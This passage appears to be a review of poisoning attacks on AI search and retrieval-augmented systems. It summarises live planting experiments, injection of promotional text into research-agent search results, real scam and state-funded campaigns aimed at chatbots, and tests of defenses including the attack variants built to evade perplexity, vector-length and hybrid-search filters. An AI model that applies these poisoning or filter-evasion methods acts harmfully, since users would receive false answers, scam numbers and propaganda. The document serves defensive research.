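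*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026), an article in the trade publication Search Engine Journal, accurately reports that in this test four English-language tools cited the invented concept and the other topics mostly failed. Of those four tools, only Perplexity cited an article on the debate, and none cited one on the keyboard. The invented concept also failed in some cases, as DeepSeek and Qwen never cited it and Perplexity linked to the articles in 13 answers without repeating any of the planted details.

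The researchers had more success in a further test, for which they invented ten more subjects, including a toy, a theme park and a bookstore, and published three posts on each. Nine of the ten subjects drew at least one citation within a week. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated a planted detail, but the citation rate for individual subjects ranged from zero to 58%. The subject that was never cited was an aroma storage box, whose name the tools seem to have misread. DeepSeek again cited none of the posts. The test shows that the success with the Cactus Gravity Protocol was not a fluke, but because all ten subjects were invented, it provides little evidence about subjects that people already write about.

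### Why a subject with no competing pages is an easy case

If nobody has written about a subject, almost any page that mentions it can reach the top results. An invented name also makes the user's question much easier to guess, because someone who wants to know about the Cactus Gravity Protocol will probably type its name, and only the planted articles contain it.

The language model's task also differs. In PoisonedRAG, the attack often had to displace a right answer, but an invented concept has none, so a tool's best response is that it found no reliable source. A high success rate therefore shows that tools will repeat an unsupported claim when they find nothing else, but not that they would repeat it if they also found good evidence against it.

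Subjects with little or no reliable coverage are called data voids. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, studied 56 of them in business, health, law, politics and technology. They published one page on each subject and, 25 days later, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the subjects in neutral, excited and skeptical tones, collecting 504 answers. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers. In nearly all of these, the tool both used the page and linked to it, but seven only listed the link.

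Success rates were similar across tools, ranging from 30% to 33%. The rate was 28% for skeptical questions and 34% for excited ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. Answers that used a planted page were more likely to include a caution when the user sounded skeptical (41%) than when the user sounded neutral (16%).

Every question behind these figures contained the planted term or claim, because the researchers assumed that someone had already led the user to the subject, for example through a forum post. They did not rely on general questions, such as which supplements are safe for children, to lead to a page about one invented supplement. An attacker who relies on a data void has to get people to ask something new rather than predict what they already ask.

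The study also gives weak evidence that a false page appears in fewer answers when it competes with more coverage. Some of the pages attached false claims to recent news events, and four of these each appeared in at least eight of the nine answers about them. A page that used the Epstein files, a heavily covered story, appeared in one of nine. But this comparison rests on a single page, and Guerra and colleagues leave a proper comparison with well-covered subjects to future work.

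Liu and colleagues' three topics differed in both the kind of question asked and the amount of existing coverage, so their results don't isolate the effect of competition either. A fair test would vary only the number of accurate pages about a single subject. Chen and colleagues did this on a small scale in the laboratory, and their attack succeeded less often when the index held extra accurate documents.

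Many laboratory indexes resemble a data void, so success with invented subjects on live tools doesn't confirm that high laboratory success rates would carry over to subjects with hundreds of good pages. The debate about programmers is the closest to such a subject in these live tests, and the planted details appeared in only about 1% of answers over the week. But the researchers had not tuned their articles to a retriever, as some laboratory attackers do, so a more determined attacker might do better.

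### Adding text to pages that already rank

An attacker may be able to avoid much of the competition by adding text to a page that search engines already return. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. Deep-research agents run many searches for each question and write a report from the results. An outsider can't predict all of those searches, but Zhang and colleagues found that differently worded questions on a topic often led to the same few pages on sites where anyone can post.

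Researchers tested three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, with 176 questions in 11 groups, on subjects such as restaurants, antivirus software and canceling a subscription. The agents searched the live web through Google. In the main test, the researchers intercepted the results and, without changing anything on the web, added about 13 words promoting a fictitious product or business to the search snippet of one frequently returned page.

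The altered text reached the agents in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent. When it did, the report named the fictitious product or business 38% to 51% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives about 22% of all reports for OmniThink, 31% for Co-STORM and 38% for STORM. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues give the 38% to 51% figure without saying that it covers only runs where the altered text reached the agent, which makes the attack look more successful than it was. As a control, they checked runs in which the altered text was not returned, and none of those reports mentioned the fictitious name.

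When the agents read whole discussion threads instead of short snippets, the planted text made up at most 4% of each thread. Even so, the reports named the fictitious entity in 30% to 53% of the runs where the search returned the altered thread.

Results varied widely by topic. For questions about muscle-building and weight-loss supplements, the altered page almost never came up, because few pages with user posts appeared repeatedly in the searches. When the agents did receive the planted recommendation, they named it in at most 30% of runs about cryptocurrencies, but in at least 67% of runs about alternatives to a roadside assistance service. In a later simulation with 460 questions about little-studied supplements, reports recommended an invented compound 10% of the time.

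Zhang and colleagues write that the attacker doesn't need to know how the user will phrase a question, but their simulated attacker had considerable help. The researchers chose the page to alter by looking at what the agents retrieved for the test questions, and the model that wrote the planted text was given 80% of the questions in each group. This setup resembles the laboratory attacks in which the attacker has a sample of questions on a topic. An attacker who had to guess the questions might choose a less useful page. The rates also may not apply to current products, because the agents used GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old language model.

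The researchers only counted the sources that OpenAI's and Google's research agents cited for the same 176 questions, and did not attack ChatGPT or Gemini. Press coverage made the study sound like an attack on commercial tools, and Caswell (2026), in *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams*, named both as examples of the tools at risk. User-generated pages accounted for 623 of the 5,157 citations from Google's agent and three of the 748 from OpenAI's. Google's agent may be exposed to this kind of manipulation, but the count doesn't show how often it would succeed.

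### What live tests add and what they lack

Live tests include obstacles that most laboratory experiments skip, such as getting search engines to discover the pages. Guerra and colleagues left 15 pages for search engines to discover unaided, and none appeared in any answer. Google had indexed the other 41 pages, and the success rate among those was 42%. Similarly, in a test by Liu and colleagues on little-known travel destinations, 40 articles on one self-hosted site produced no citations within a week.

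Live tests also show how long an attack takes to work and how long it lasts. Some tools cited the Fudan articles within a day, while others took more than five days. The researchers deleted all the articles after the eleventh day, but several tools still cited them during the four remaining days of the test. A search engine or an AI tool may keep its own copy of a deleted page.

Live tests don't show what happens inside the tools. When DeepSeek cites nothing, an outsider can't tell whether its search engine missed the articles or ranked them too low, or whether DeepSeek found them but left them out of the answer. The Cornell researchers could separate these stages because they used open-source agents they controlled, but this meant they didn't test commercial products directly.

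Live results are also hard to repeat because both the tools and the web change. Guerra and colleagues queried the tools daily and chose their final sample once more than 80% of the outcomes matched the previous run, so up to a fifth could still differ between runs.

Liu and colleagues' 1,004 answers came from only three topics and a small set of questions repeated every day. Their confidence intervals treat the answers as independent, so they are too narrow as a guide to new topics. Results can depend heavily on the subject. Guerra and colleagues attribute about 37% of the variation left unexplained by their other factors to differences between the 56 subjects. In an extreme case, Liu and colleagues paid a marketing service $14 to promote an invented research topic. Within an hour of publication, Doubao, a Chinese tool, cited one of the resulting posts and repeated planted details. The purchase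 shows that such a service can succeed, but not how often it does.

### Safeguards and company responses

The Cornell group considered it unethical to publish poisoned content on the live web, so they ran a simulation. The other two groups published theirs but tried to keep it harmless. Guerra and colleagues discarded subjects that might encourage dangerous behavior or feed existing conspiracy theories, used fictional people and organizations, and took every page offline afterward. Liu and colleagues excluded health, finance, politics and public safety. They deleted the posts they controlled, but could only request the removal of those the marketing service had published.

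Some of their travel posts seem to conflict with these rules. Liu and colleagues say these posts avoided safety and medical claims, but the planted details they list for real destinations include toxic gas and water pollution above a health threshold.

False content can also spread in ways its creators did not intend. The researcher Osmanovic Thunström described an invented disease, bixonimania, in fake scientific papers. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that the main author's name translated as "the Lying Loser" and that the text admitted it was made up. Chatbots still presented the disease as real, although they could have learned about it in training rather than through search. Smithsonian magazine reported that some scientists later cited the fake papers. According to NDTV, the chatbots began to change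 their answers after the experiment became public.

Liu and colleagues sent their findings to all ten companies or services. Doubao, Qwen, Kimi, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI acknowledged the findings and indicated that they would consider them in future product work, but the researchers report no specific fixes. Antipov (2026) reported in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* that, after the Cornell study, Reddit said it had long fought spam, bots and coordinated campaigns and may ask the owners of suspicious automated accounts to prove they are human. Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, used the Cornell study to explain why such a rule is hard to enforce at the source.

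## Reported campaigns against search and AI answers

Criminals, government contractors and pranksters have also planted content that search engines and AI tools later used. Reports of these campaigns vary in how well they show which questions the attackers expected, whether a tool retrieved the content, and whether anyone was harmed.

### Search terms from public lists

Long before AI assistants existed, criminals could look up what people were searching for. Around 2010, Google published Hot Trends, a list of 20 fast-rising searches updated about every hour. Some criminals filled hacked websites with text on these subjects and tried to sell visitors fake antivirus software. Others ran sites that surrounded a few lines of copied news with advertisements. John and colleagues found that over 95% of the terms used in search manipulation were on Google's list.

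For *Fashion Crimes* (2011), Moore, Leontiadis and Christin searched for trending terms on Google and Yahoo every four hours for nine months. In the final three months, they also checked whether the results led to malware. As a control, they ran the same checks on terms that are always popular.

| | Trending terms | Always-popular terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms checked for malware | 6,946 | 495 |
| Terms with malware in the results at any time | 1,232 (18%) | 123 (25%) |
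| Terms with undetected malware at a given moment | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Estimated monthly visits to undetected malware | about 49,000 | about 28,500 |

"Undetected" means the site was not yet on the blacklist Google supplies to browsers. The always-popular terms have the higher figure in the second row because the researchers checked them for the whole three months, while most trending terms soon dropped off the list. At any moment, trending terms were about ten times as likely as always-popular terms to lead to undetected malware. Only 0.08% of the results for trending terms led to malware of any kind, but even a very low rate can expose many people.

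Moore and colleagues estimated the harm instead of observing it. They calculated visits from search volumes and the usual share of clicks at each rank, then applied figures from three fake-antivirus businesses, in which 2.16% of the people exposed had paid an average of $58. By their estimate, the criminals earned about $61,000 a month from roughly 1,060 buyers. The advertising sites appeared for 77% of trending terms and brought in an estimated $98,000 a month before costs.

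Knowing what people were searching for did not guarantee a high rank. Malware appeared for 38% of trending terms that peaked at fewer than 1,000 searches a day, but for only 6.2% of those that peaked above 100,000. It was also rarer for terms that cost advertisers more. Moore and colleagues suggest that legitimate sites compete harder for valuable searches, though search engines may also police those searches more closely.

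In February 2011, Google changed its ranking to remove low-quality pages. The advertising sites' share of Google's top ten results for trending terms fell from 3.1% to 0.47%, and estimated visits to them from Google fell by 47%. Visits from Yahoo and Bing rose by 11%, so total visits fell by only 31%.

### Fake customer-support numbers

Attackers can easily predict that people will ask how to reach a company, even without a list of trending searches. In September 2026, three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, described campaigns that exploit such questions, which they called Dark Sourcery. According to *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (Globes, 2026), scammers publish false phone numbers for well-known companies where search engines and chatbots will find them. Someone who asks how to cancel a flight or when a bank branch opens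 may receive the scammers' number. A professional-sounding call center answers and offers real help, but charges far more than the official rate.

The researchers detected active attacks on 374 brands, mainly airlines, travel platforms and banks, including Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. Thousands of new posts appear every day on social networks and on government and university websites. AI tools can still get the numbers from archived copies after a site removes the original post. Similarly, some tools in Liu and colleagues' live test still cited deleted articles.

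The figure of 374 refers to brands under attack, not to answers that contained a false number. Globes reports that the researchers documented active scams, but doesn't report how often any tool repeated the numbers or how many victims there were. When the researchers reported their findings, Google replied that misleading AI answers were "out of scope" for its program that rewards people for finding security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because its models' answers vary from one query to the next. That variation doesn't justify dismissing the problem, since testers can repeat each question many times and count how often the false number appears.

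Earlier reports described the same kind of fraud. Gizmodo covered findings by Aurascape, an AI security company, that scammers had got their phone numbers into answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (OECD, 2025), says that victims reported financial losses and unauthorized charges. The entry is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence of how the losses happened.

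Tech Edition (2025) reports that a 65-year-old man lost more than $3,000 after searching Google for "Swiggy call centre". Swiggy, an Indian food delivery company, warns people about fake phone lines and has no customer line of its own, so a page with a false number did not have to outrank a real one. Google's AI Mode also listed phone numbers when asked about Swiggy, but the account of the man's loss mentions only a Google search, so he may have found the number in an ordinary result.

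### Phishing pages and fake shops

Questions about where to log in or shop are just as predictable. In June 2026 the security company Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and retailers, phrasing the questions as a customer might. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) reports malicious links in about 49 of the 2,905 answers (1.7%). Of all 20,706 links, 0.28% were malicious, and Perplexity returned more of these than any other assistant tested. In one case, the first link in a Copilot answer led to a fake Wells Fargo login page. In another, an AI search tool recommended a fake shop to someone asking for the official website of Kohl's, an American department store.

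These answers show that the tools retrieved criminals' pages. But Netcraft asked the questions itself and reports no victims. It attributes the problem to generative engine optimization, which means designing pages to appear in AI answers, but its data don't show that anyone designed these pages for that purpose. Criminals may have made a fake login page for victims who click a link in an email. Netcraft cites a Fudan University study in which content written for AI search got into answers more often than ordinary search spam. The study shows that such methods can work, but not that these criminals used them.

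In Netcraft's study from the year before, *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 brands. Of the web addresses in the answers, 34% did not belong to the brand, mostly because the model had invented an address or given one that nobody was using. A criminal could register such an address later, but nobody had planted a page for the model to find. The 34% counts wrong addresses and the later 0.28% counts malicious ones, so the drop doesn't mean that the tools became safer. Perplexity had already retrieved a phishing page in one 2025 case, giving it as the first source for the Wells Fargo login, according to SC Media's *Incorrect links output by LLMs could lead to phishing, researchers say*.

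A study by the company Podqi found higher rates for shopping questions. Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, including where to buy them and what their regional websites were. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky shop, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it.

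Podqi's rates are probably higher than Netcraft's partly because Podqi counted more kinds of site as risky, including shops that sell knockoffs. It also included smaller brands, which were the most likely to lose their place to a risky shop. A small brand usually has fewer web pages about it and may have no regional website, so an imitation has fewer pages to outrank.

### State-funded websites

In the cases above, investigators infer the planters' aims from the pages, but for one political campaign there is documentary evidence. US law requires people who work for foreign governments to disclose their contracts and the material they publish. According to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan* (2026), these disclosures show that Israel hired Clock Tower X, the firm of former Trump campaign manager Brad Parscale, for work that included "GPT framing results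 on GPT conversations". The $46.5 million contract also covered other work.

Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that Market Brew, a search-modeling company in which Parscale's firm invests, created nine websites with content meant to suit AI platforms. The company then built a simulated AI platform and tested whether that platform drew on the sites. One site presents Israel as committed to peace, and another argues that Hamas's designation as a terrorist group reflects a global consensus. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* counts eleven such sites, all run by Clock Tower X under separate identities.

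A second operation, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, looks like an American think tank. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that an American advertising firm, Piro, runs it with Israeli money. The institute's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) appears in a disclosure filed in August 2026, which links the institute's material to work for a foreign client. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) counted 124 reports published in nine days, totaling more than 560,000 words, or about 4,500 words each. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026), 73 of them appeared within two days, and Piro received nearly a million dollars through subcontracts.

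The institute's titles show unusually clearly which questions it expects users to ask. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) quotes one title, about whether Israel is deliberately starving people in Gaza, that is close to what a user might type. However, the outlet calls this only a "likely" attempt to influence chatbots, and 404 Media writes that the site "appears designed" for language models. Question titles also suit ordinary search engines, so the evidence of intent is weaker than for Clock Tower X.

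YAC News reports that Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT have cited the Israeli-funded material, which is some evidence that they retrieved it. As in Liu and colleagues' live test, a citation doesn't show that the answer adopted the material's claims. Counting citations can also miss some influence, because a model trained on the text could repeat it without naming a source. None of this shows that an answer changed anyone's opinion.

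### Targeting AI systems or filling gaps

Researchers also dispute whether Russian propaganda networks write text for chatbots to pick up or merely fill gaps where little else has been written. Ynetnews' *From Russia to Iran* reports on work by NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, which presents a Russian network called Pravda as an example of manipulation through AI. If such networks merely fill gaps, chatbots would cite Pravda mainly when a question concerns a story that reliable outlets have not covered, and rarely otherwise.

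The two views can both be right, because one is about the publishers' intent and the other is about why a tool retrieves their pages. A network might target chatbots but succeed only where its pages have no competition. The results also depend on the test questions, since a question about an obscure false story, like the questions about invented subjects in the live tests, leads to the few sites that carry it. A better test would use ordinary questions as well as leading ones, and check whether tools stop citing those sites once reliable pages address the story.

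The fraud cases give some support to the idea that planted pages are easier to retrieve where legitimate content is missing or scarce. Swiggy has no phone line, smaller brands fared worse in Podqi's study, and malware was most common for little-searched trending terms. But such a gap is not always necessary, since Copilot listed an imitation Wells Fargo login page first even though the bank is one of the largest in the United States and has a real login page.

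AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group that openly posts false text for AI systems to repeat. Its members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026, and for a time DuckDuckGo's AI summary repeated this to people who asked whether the president was dead. Few pages answer that question directly, even for someone as widely covered as Trump, because news outlets seldom publish articles confirming that a president is still alive. The group's intent and the retrieval of its posts are both clear. The article reports no harm, the answer seems to have been corrected, and Reddit took no action because it considers the group satire.

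### Limits of case reports

These reports cannot show how common successful attacks are, because none measures them across the questions people actually ask. Netcraft and Podqi give percentages, but only for questions they chose themselves. Other reports are less precise. For example, ESET New Zealand's *Kiwis Warned as AI Search Results Direct Users to Scam Sites* (2026) reported that ChatGPT results were "routinely" sending people to unsafe sites, which doesn't specify how often this happened.

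Many of the findings also come from security companies that benefit from concern about the problem. Netcraft sells services that take down fraudulent sites and advises brands to find and remove them. Its measurements may still be accurate, but companies choose which brands to test and which examples to publish. Failed campaigns are unlikely to be reported, and successful ones may go unnoticed if victims never learn where a false number came from.

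The cases also provide little evidence about the methods in the laboratory experiments, because none of them requires passages tuned to a retriever's embeddings. A plain page with a company's name and a phone number may be enough, particularly if the company publishes no number of its own. Market Brew's work for Israel comes closest to the laboratory attacks, because the company tested its sites against a simulated AI platform before relying on real ones. But a simulation that returns the planted sites doesn't show how often ChatGPT would do so, and the reported citations don't show whether the testing made any difference.

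## Tests of defenses in the corpus and the retriever

Before anyone asks a question, the operator of a search system can defend against poisoned passages by checking text as it enters the corpus, using a retriever that is harder to manipulate, or restricting whose text is accepted. In tests, several of these measures greatly reduce retrieval of garbled text tuned to one retriever, but readable false text gets past most of them.

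### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For a passage of *n* tokens, it is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

where *P* is the probability the model gives each token after reading the earlier ones. A perplexity of 30 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 30 equally likely tokens. A perplexity filter removes passages above a threshold, which catches the strings of unrelated words that many attacks produce.

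Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a perplexity filter on E5, with ten planted passages per topic. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any legitimate passage, so the filter removed no legitimate text. Even this lenient threshold caught their standard attack, which had reached the top ten for 70% of held-out questions. They built three variants to evade the filter, and all three kept most of their success. One variant was designed to match the perplexity of an average legitimate passage. Catching such passages would require a threshold low enough to remove roughly half of the legitimate text. Some of the fluent passages would still puzzle a human reader, because the filter checks only whether each word plausibly follows the ones before it.

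The right threshold also depends on the corpus. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) reports that typical web text has a perplexity of 20 to 40 under GPT-2, and technical documentation 50 to 80. A threshold suited to web text would remove many legitimate manuals, while one high enough to keep them would let more poisoned text through.

No perplexity threshold works against poisoned text that reads naturally throughout. Chen and colleagues measured perplexity with a small Qwen3 model, which assigns most text a much lower perplexity than GPT-2 does. The median was about 2.7 for both the genuine biomedical documents and the false ones generated by their attack, MIRAGE. It was close to 150 for an older attack that produces strings of words.

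### Using a language model to screen documents

A language model can also read each new document and judge whether someone has tampered with it. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini this way on the biomedical documents from their single-fact tests. It flagged no unpoisoned documents. The table shows how many poisoned documents it flagged for each attack, and how often the retriever returned that attack's document without a defense.

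| Attack | Poisoned document in the top five | Poisoned documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned word strings (GCG) | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Evolved word strings (DIGA) | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Adaptation of Zhong and colleagues' method | 66.0% | 86.4% |
| Prompt injection | 59.6% | 27.6% |
| MIRAGE | 75.7% | 2.6% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 69.6% | 1.1% |
| Natural-looking false documents (PARADOX) | 38.8% | 0.6% |

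The model always caught two of the attacks, but the retriever almost never returned their documents anyway. Screening would cut the retrieval success of the attack in the third row from 66% to about 9%, if the model is equally likely to flag retrieved and unretrieved documents. It would make almost no difference to the last three attacks.

The model was told to look for signs such as embedded commands, garbled content and odd formatting, but a well-written document with one false fact may show none of them. Chen and colleagues suggest checking documents for factual consistency or for finer details of writing style, but tested neither idea.

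### Vector-length filters

Because dot-product scoring favors long vectors, an operator can remove passages whose vectors exceed a set length. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this filter on Contriever-MS, again with a threshold that no legitimate passage exceeded. Without the filter, an attack using ten passages reached the top ten results for 99.9% of held-out questions on a topic. The filter removed these passages, and a version of the attack designed to evade it reached the top ten for only 9.6% of questions.

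This is a much better result against an adaptive attack than the perplexity filter achieved. The attack relied on long vectors to rank highly, so shortening them also made them rank lower. But the 9.6% comes from one variant on one retriever, and Ben-Tov and Sharif expect that attackers could improve on it.

The filter does not help when the retriever uses cosine similarity. An operator could switch a dot-product retriever to cosine scoring to remove the advantage of long vectors, but a model trained for dot products might then rank legitimate passages less accurately.

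### Looking for outliers in the corpus

Other checks compare each document with the rest of the corpus. Thornton tested several on 96,561 Wikipedia articles and 67,941 posts from a question-and-answer site about computer security. The poisoned documents contained harmful instructions on security subjects. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, is high only if a check finds most of the poisoned documents and raises few false alarms.

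| What the check looks for | F1 on Wikipedia | F1 on the security site |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| An embedding far from the corpus average | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Documents that often appear together in results | 0.182 | 0.003 |
| Documents returned mostly for sensitive questions | 0.632 | 0.171 |

Every check did much worse on the security site. Words such as "bypass" and "injection" stand out in an encyclopedia but are ordinary in a discussion of computer security. A filter that works on a general benchmark may therefore fail on a specialist collection, where an attacker's text resembles the legitimate text. Pathak and Sharma's classifier had a similar problem when legitimate uploads on niche subjects resembled the attacks.

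The last check did best, but the operator has to know in advance which questions are sensitive. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.01% of documents, it caught 66.7% of the poison on Wikipedia and 16.7% on the security site. These rates are very rough, because they are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests each corpus held only about six poisoned documents. Thornton reports about seven to ten false alarms "per day", but those numbers are 0.01% of each corpus, so they seem to describe one pass through the documents and not a day's traffic.

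### Does BM25 still resist poisoning?

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues planted 50 passages of 50 tokens each to try to reach questions on every subject, but BM25 returned none of them. A passage that short has room for the rarer words of only a few questions.

That obstacle mostly disappears when the attacker has a narrow target. When the attacker knew the question, BM25 returned planted text every time in one of Sung and colleagues' tests and almost every time in Hu and colleagues'. The 0% result is therefore good evidence that BM25 resists garbled passages aimed at everyone, but not that it resists readable passages aimed at one subject.

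Hybrid search had little effect on MIRAGE in the single-fact biomedical test, and the result was similar when one document had to cover many facts. In the many-fact test, Chen and colleagues found that hybrid search lowered retrieval success from 40.2% to 38.4% and the share of all questions with a false answer from about 19% to 17%. MIRAGE's documents had been revised using only a dense retriever, so an attacker who also prepared for BM25 might do better.

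### A hybrid defense and an attack designed for it

Thornton reports much stronger results for hybrid search and recommends it as a first line of defense. In this attack, two planted documents have to be retrieved together. The first prepares the ground and the second contains the harmful instructions. The main test made 50 attempts on the security site, using documents tuned only for the dense retriever. The hybrid score was

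$$\text{score}=\alpha\,\hat v+(1-\alpha)\,\hat b$$

where *v̂* is the dense retriever's score and *b̂* is the BM25 score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each question. The weight α was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. "Overall success" in the table also requires that the documents seldom appear for harmless questions.

| Attack tuned for | Corpus | Search method | Both documents returned | Overall success |
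|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever | Security site, 67,941 documents | Dense | 38% | 6% |
| Dense retriever | Security site, 67,941 documents | Hybrid | 0% | 0% |
| Both methods | Security site, sample of 2,000 | Hybrid | 100% | 20–44% |
| Dense retriever | Wikipedia, sample of 2,000 | Dense | 100% | 0% |
| Dense retriever | Wikipedia, sample of 2,000 | Hybrid | 100% | 0% |

The drop from 38% to 0% is large, but with 50 failed attempts the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. The result also doesn't show that hybrid search kept out all the poison. With dense search, at least one of the two documents appeared in 72% of the attempts, and Thornton doesn't report the equivalent figure for hybrid search.

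The abstract compares two different measures. It sets the 20% to 44% success rate of an adaptive attack, designed for both search methods, against the 38% for dense search. The 38% is the share of attempts in which the simpler attack got both documents returned, which the adaptive attack did in 100% of attempts. The 20% to 44% is overall success, which was 6% for the simpler attack on dense search. The adaptive attack on hybrid search therefore did better on both measures than the simpler attack on dense search. This doesn't mean that hybrid search made attacks easier, because the adaptive attack was tested among only 2,000 documents and was not tried on dense search alone.

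On Wikipedia, hybrid search made no difference, and the retriever returned both documents every time. Thornton counts these attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for most harmless questions. Appearing that often is a problem for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but it might suit a spammer.

Thornton's recommendation to give BM25 at least half of the weight is also doubtful. All three weights tested stopped the simpler attack, but the adaptive attack's overall success rose with BM25's share, from 20% at 0.3 to 44% at 0.7.

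Thornton did not measure whether hybrid search reduces search quality. It may not, since it improved the results in Akarsu and colleagues' financial test. That is a good reason to use it even if it gives limited protection.

### Rerankers and reworded questions

A standard reranker did not stop MIRAGE either. In the whole-document test, it reduced retrieval success only from 40.2% to 37.4%, about as small a drop as in the single-fact test. Ordinary rerankers rank documents by relevance, so a false document about the right subject can still rank high. *ProGRank* (2026) proposes a defensive reranker that uses signals from the dense retriever to reorder the candidates for each question.

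Rewording the question before the search also had little effect. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each question, and none of the seven attacks they compared lost more than 2.3 percentage points of retrieval success. These attackers worked from imagined questions, so they did not rely on the user's exact wording. Rewording worked better in Hu and colleagues' tests of earlier attacks built for a known question.

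### Choosing a retriever

The retrievers that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested differ so much in vulnerability that choosing a less vulnerable one is a defense. The table compares seven of the nine. Search quality is given as nDCG@10, a standard score from 0 to 100% that is higher when relevant passages rank near the top. The attack used ten passages per topic.

| Retriever | Attack's retrieval success | Search quality on MS MARCO |
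|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 100.0% | 20.6% |
| Arctic | 79.0% | 41.8% |
| ANCE | 61.0% | 38.8% |
| MPNet, dot-product version | 55.6% | 40.7% |
| GTR-T5 | 45.0% | 41.2% |
| MiniLM | 37.9% | 36.5% |
| MPNet, cosine version | 26.5% | 39.7% |

It seems a retriever can search well without being highly vulnerable. An operator who replaced Arctic with the cosine version of MPNet would cut the attack's success by two-thirds and lose about two points of search quality. The attacker knew each retriever's internals and tuned the passages to it, so these results already account for an attacker who knows the operator's choice. Small differences between retrievers are less reliable, because the attack's success varied widely by topic.

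This protection disappears when the attacker knows the exact question. In that case, all nine retrievers ranked the planted passage first. The choice of retriever also matters less when the planted text is readable, and MIRAGE's documents worked about equally well against two quite different retrievers.

More elaborate retrievers are not necessarily safer. ColBERT stores many vectors for each passage and adds up the best match for each part of the question. When Zhong and colleagues planted 50 passages, at least one appeared in ColBERT's top 20 for 11.5% of held-out Natural Questions queries, or 20.1% with longer passages. With 50 of the shorter passages, the rate was 18.8% for one of the DPR models and 34.3% for ANCE, which both store a single vector per passage.

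An operator could also try to keep the choice of retriever secret. Thornton tested this idea on 156,777 documents from a network security company. Planted documents built for other collections and a different embedding model were never retrieved, but those built with the company's own embedding model ranked first or second in all three scenarios. Thornton therefore suggests using a less common embedding model. But three scenarios are very few, and attacks that use readable text, such as MIRAGE, don't require knowledge of the model.

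### Training and redesigning the retriever

Training might also help a retriever resist poisoning. In their survey, Tran and colleagues describe two training methods for making retrievers more robust. One adds "hard negatives", passages that look relevant but are not, so that the model learns to tell them apart from real answers. The other adds misspelled text so that typing errors change the embeddings less. The survey gives no figures for how much either method reduces corpus poisoning. Training on misspelled text would not obviously help against a correctly spelled false claim.

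Comparing related models gives some idea of how training affects vulnerability. Contriever-MS, which had further training on MS MARCO, was much less vulnerable than Contriever in Ben-Tov and Sharif's broad test, but almost equally vulnerable to passages aimed at a single topic. The two versions of MPNet differ more on single topics, but they also have different scoring rules and other design differences, so the gap can't be attributed to training alone.

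*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) proposes two defenses that change how a retriever handles documents without changing the language model. RAGPart splits each document into fragments, embeds them separately, and uses the similarity between the fragments and the full document to limit the effect of poisoned content. RAGMask masks parts of the text. The paper reports that both defenses reduce poisoning with little computation and remain effective against AdvRAGgen, a new attack that produces readable text. It presents AdvRAGgen as a stronger attack in general, so this does not test the defenses against an attack designed to evade them.

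### Controlling who can add text

An operator can judge a passage by its source instead of its wording or embedding. Pathak and Sharma's limit on filters does not apply to such checks. Tran and colleagues' survey describes how several proposals work but doesn't report how much poison they keep out. RAGRank adds a score for the source's authority to the retrieval score. Other systems remove hidden instructions from web pages or have several parties validate documents before indexing them.

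The best field evidence on source scoring comes from ordinary web search, where Google's 2011 ranking change pushed most of the advertising sites that Moore and colleagues were tracking out of its top results. Liu and colleagues could not get articles on their own site cited, which also suggests that new, unknown sites have trouble getting noticed. Neither finding comes from a controlled test in a RAG system.

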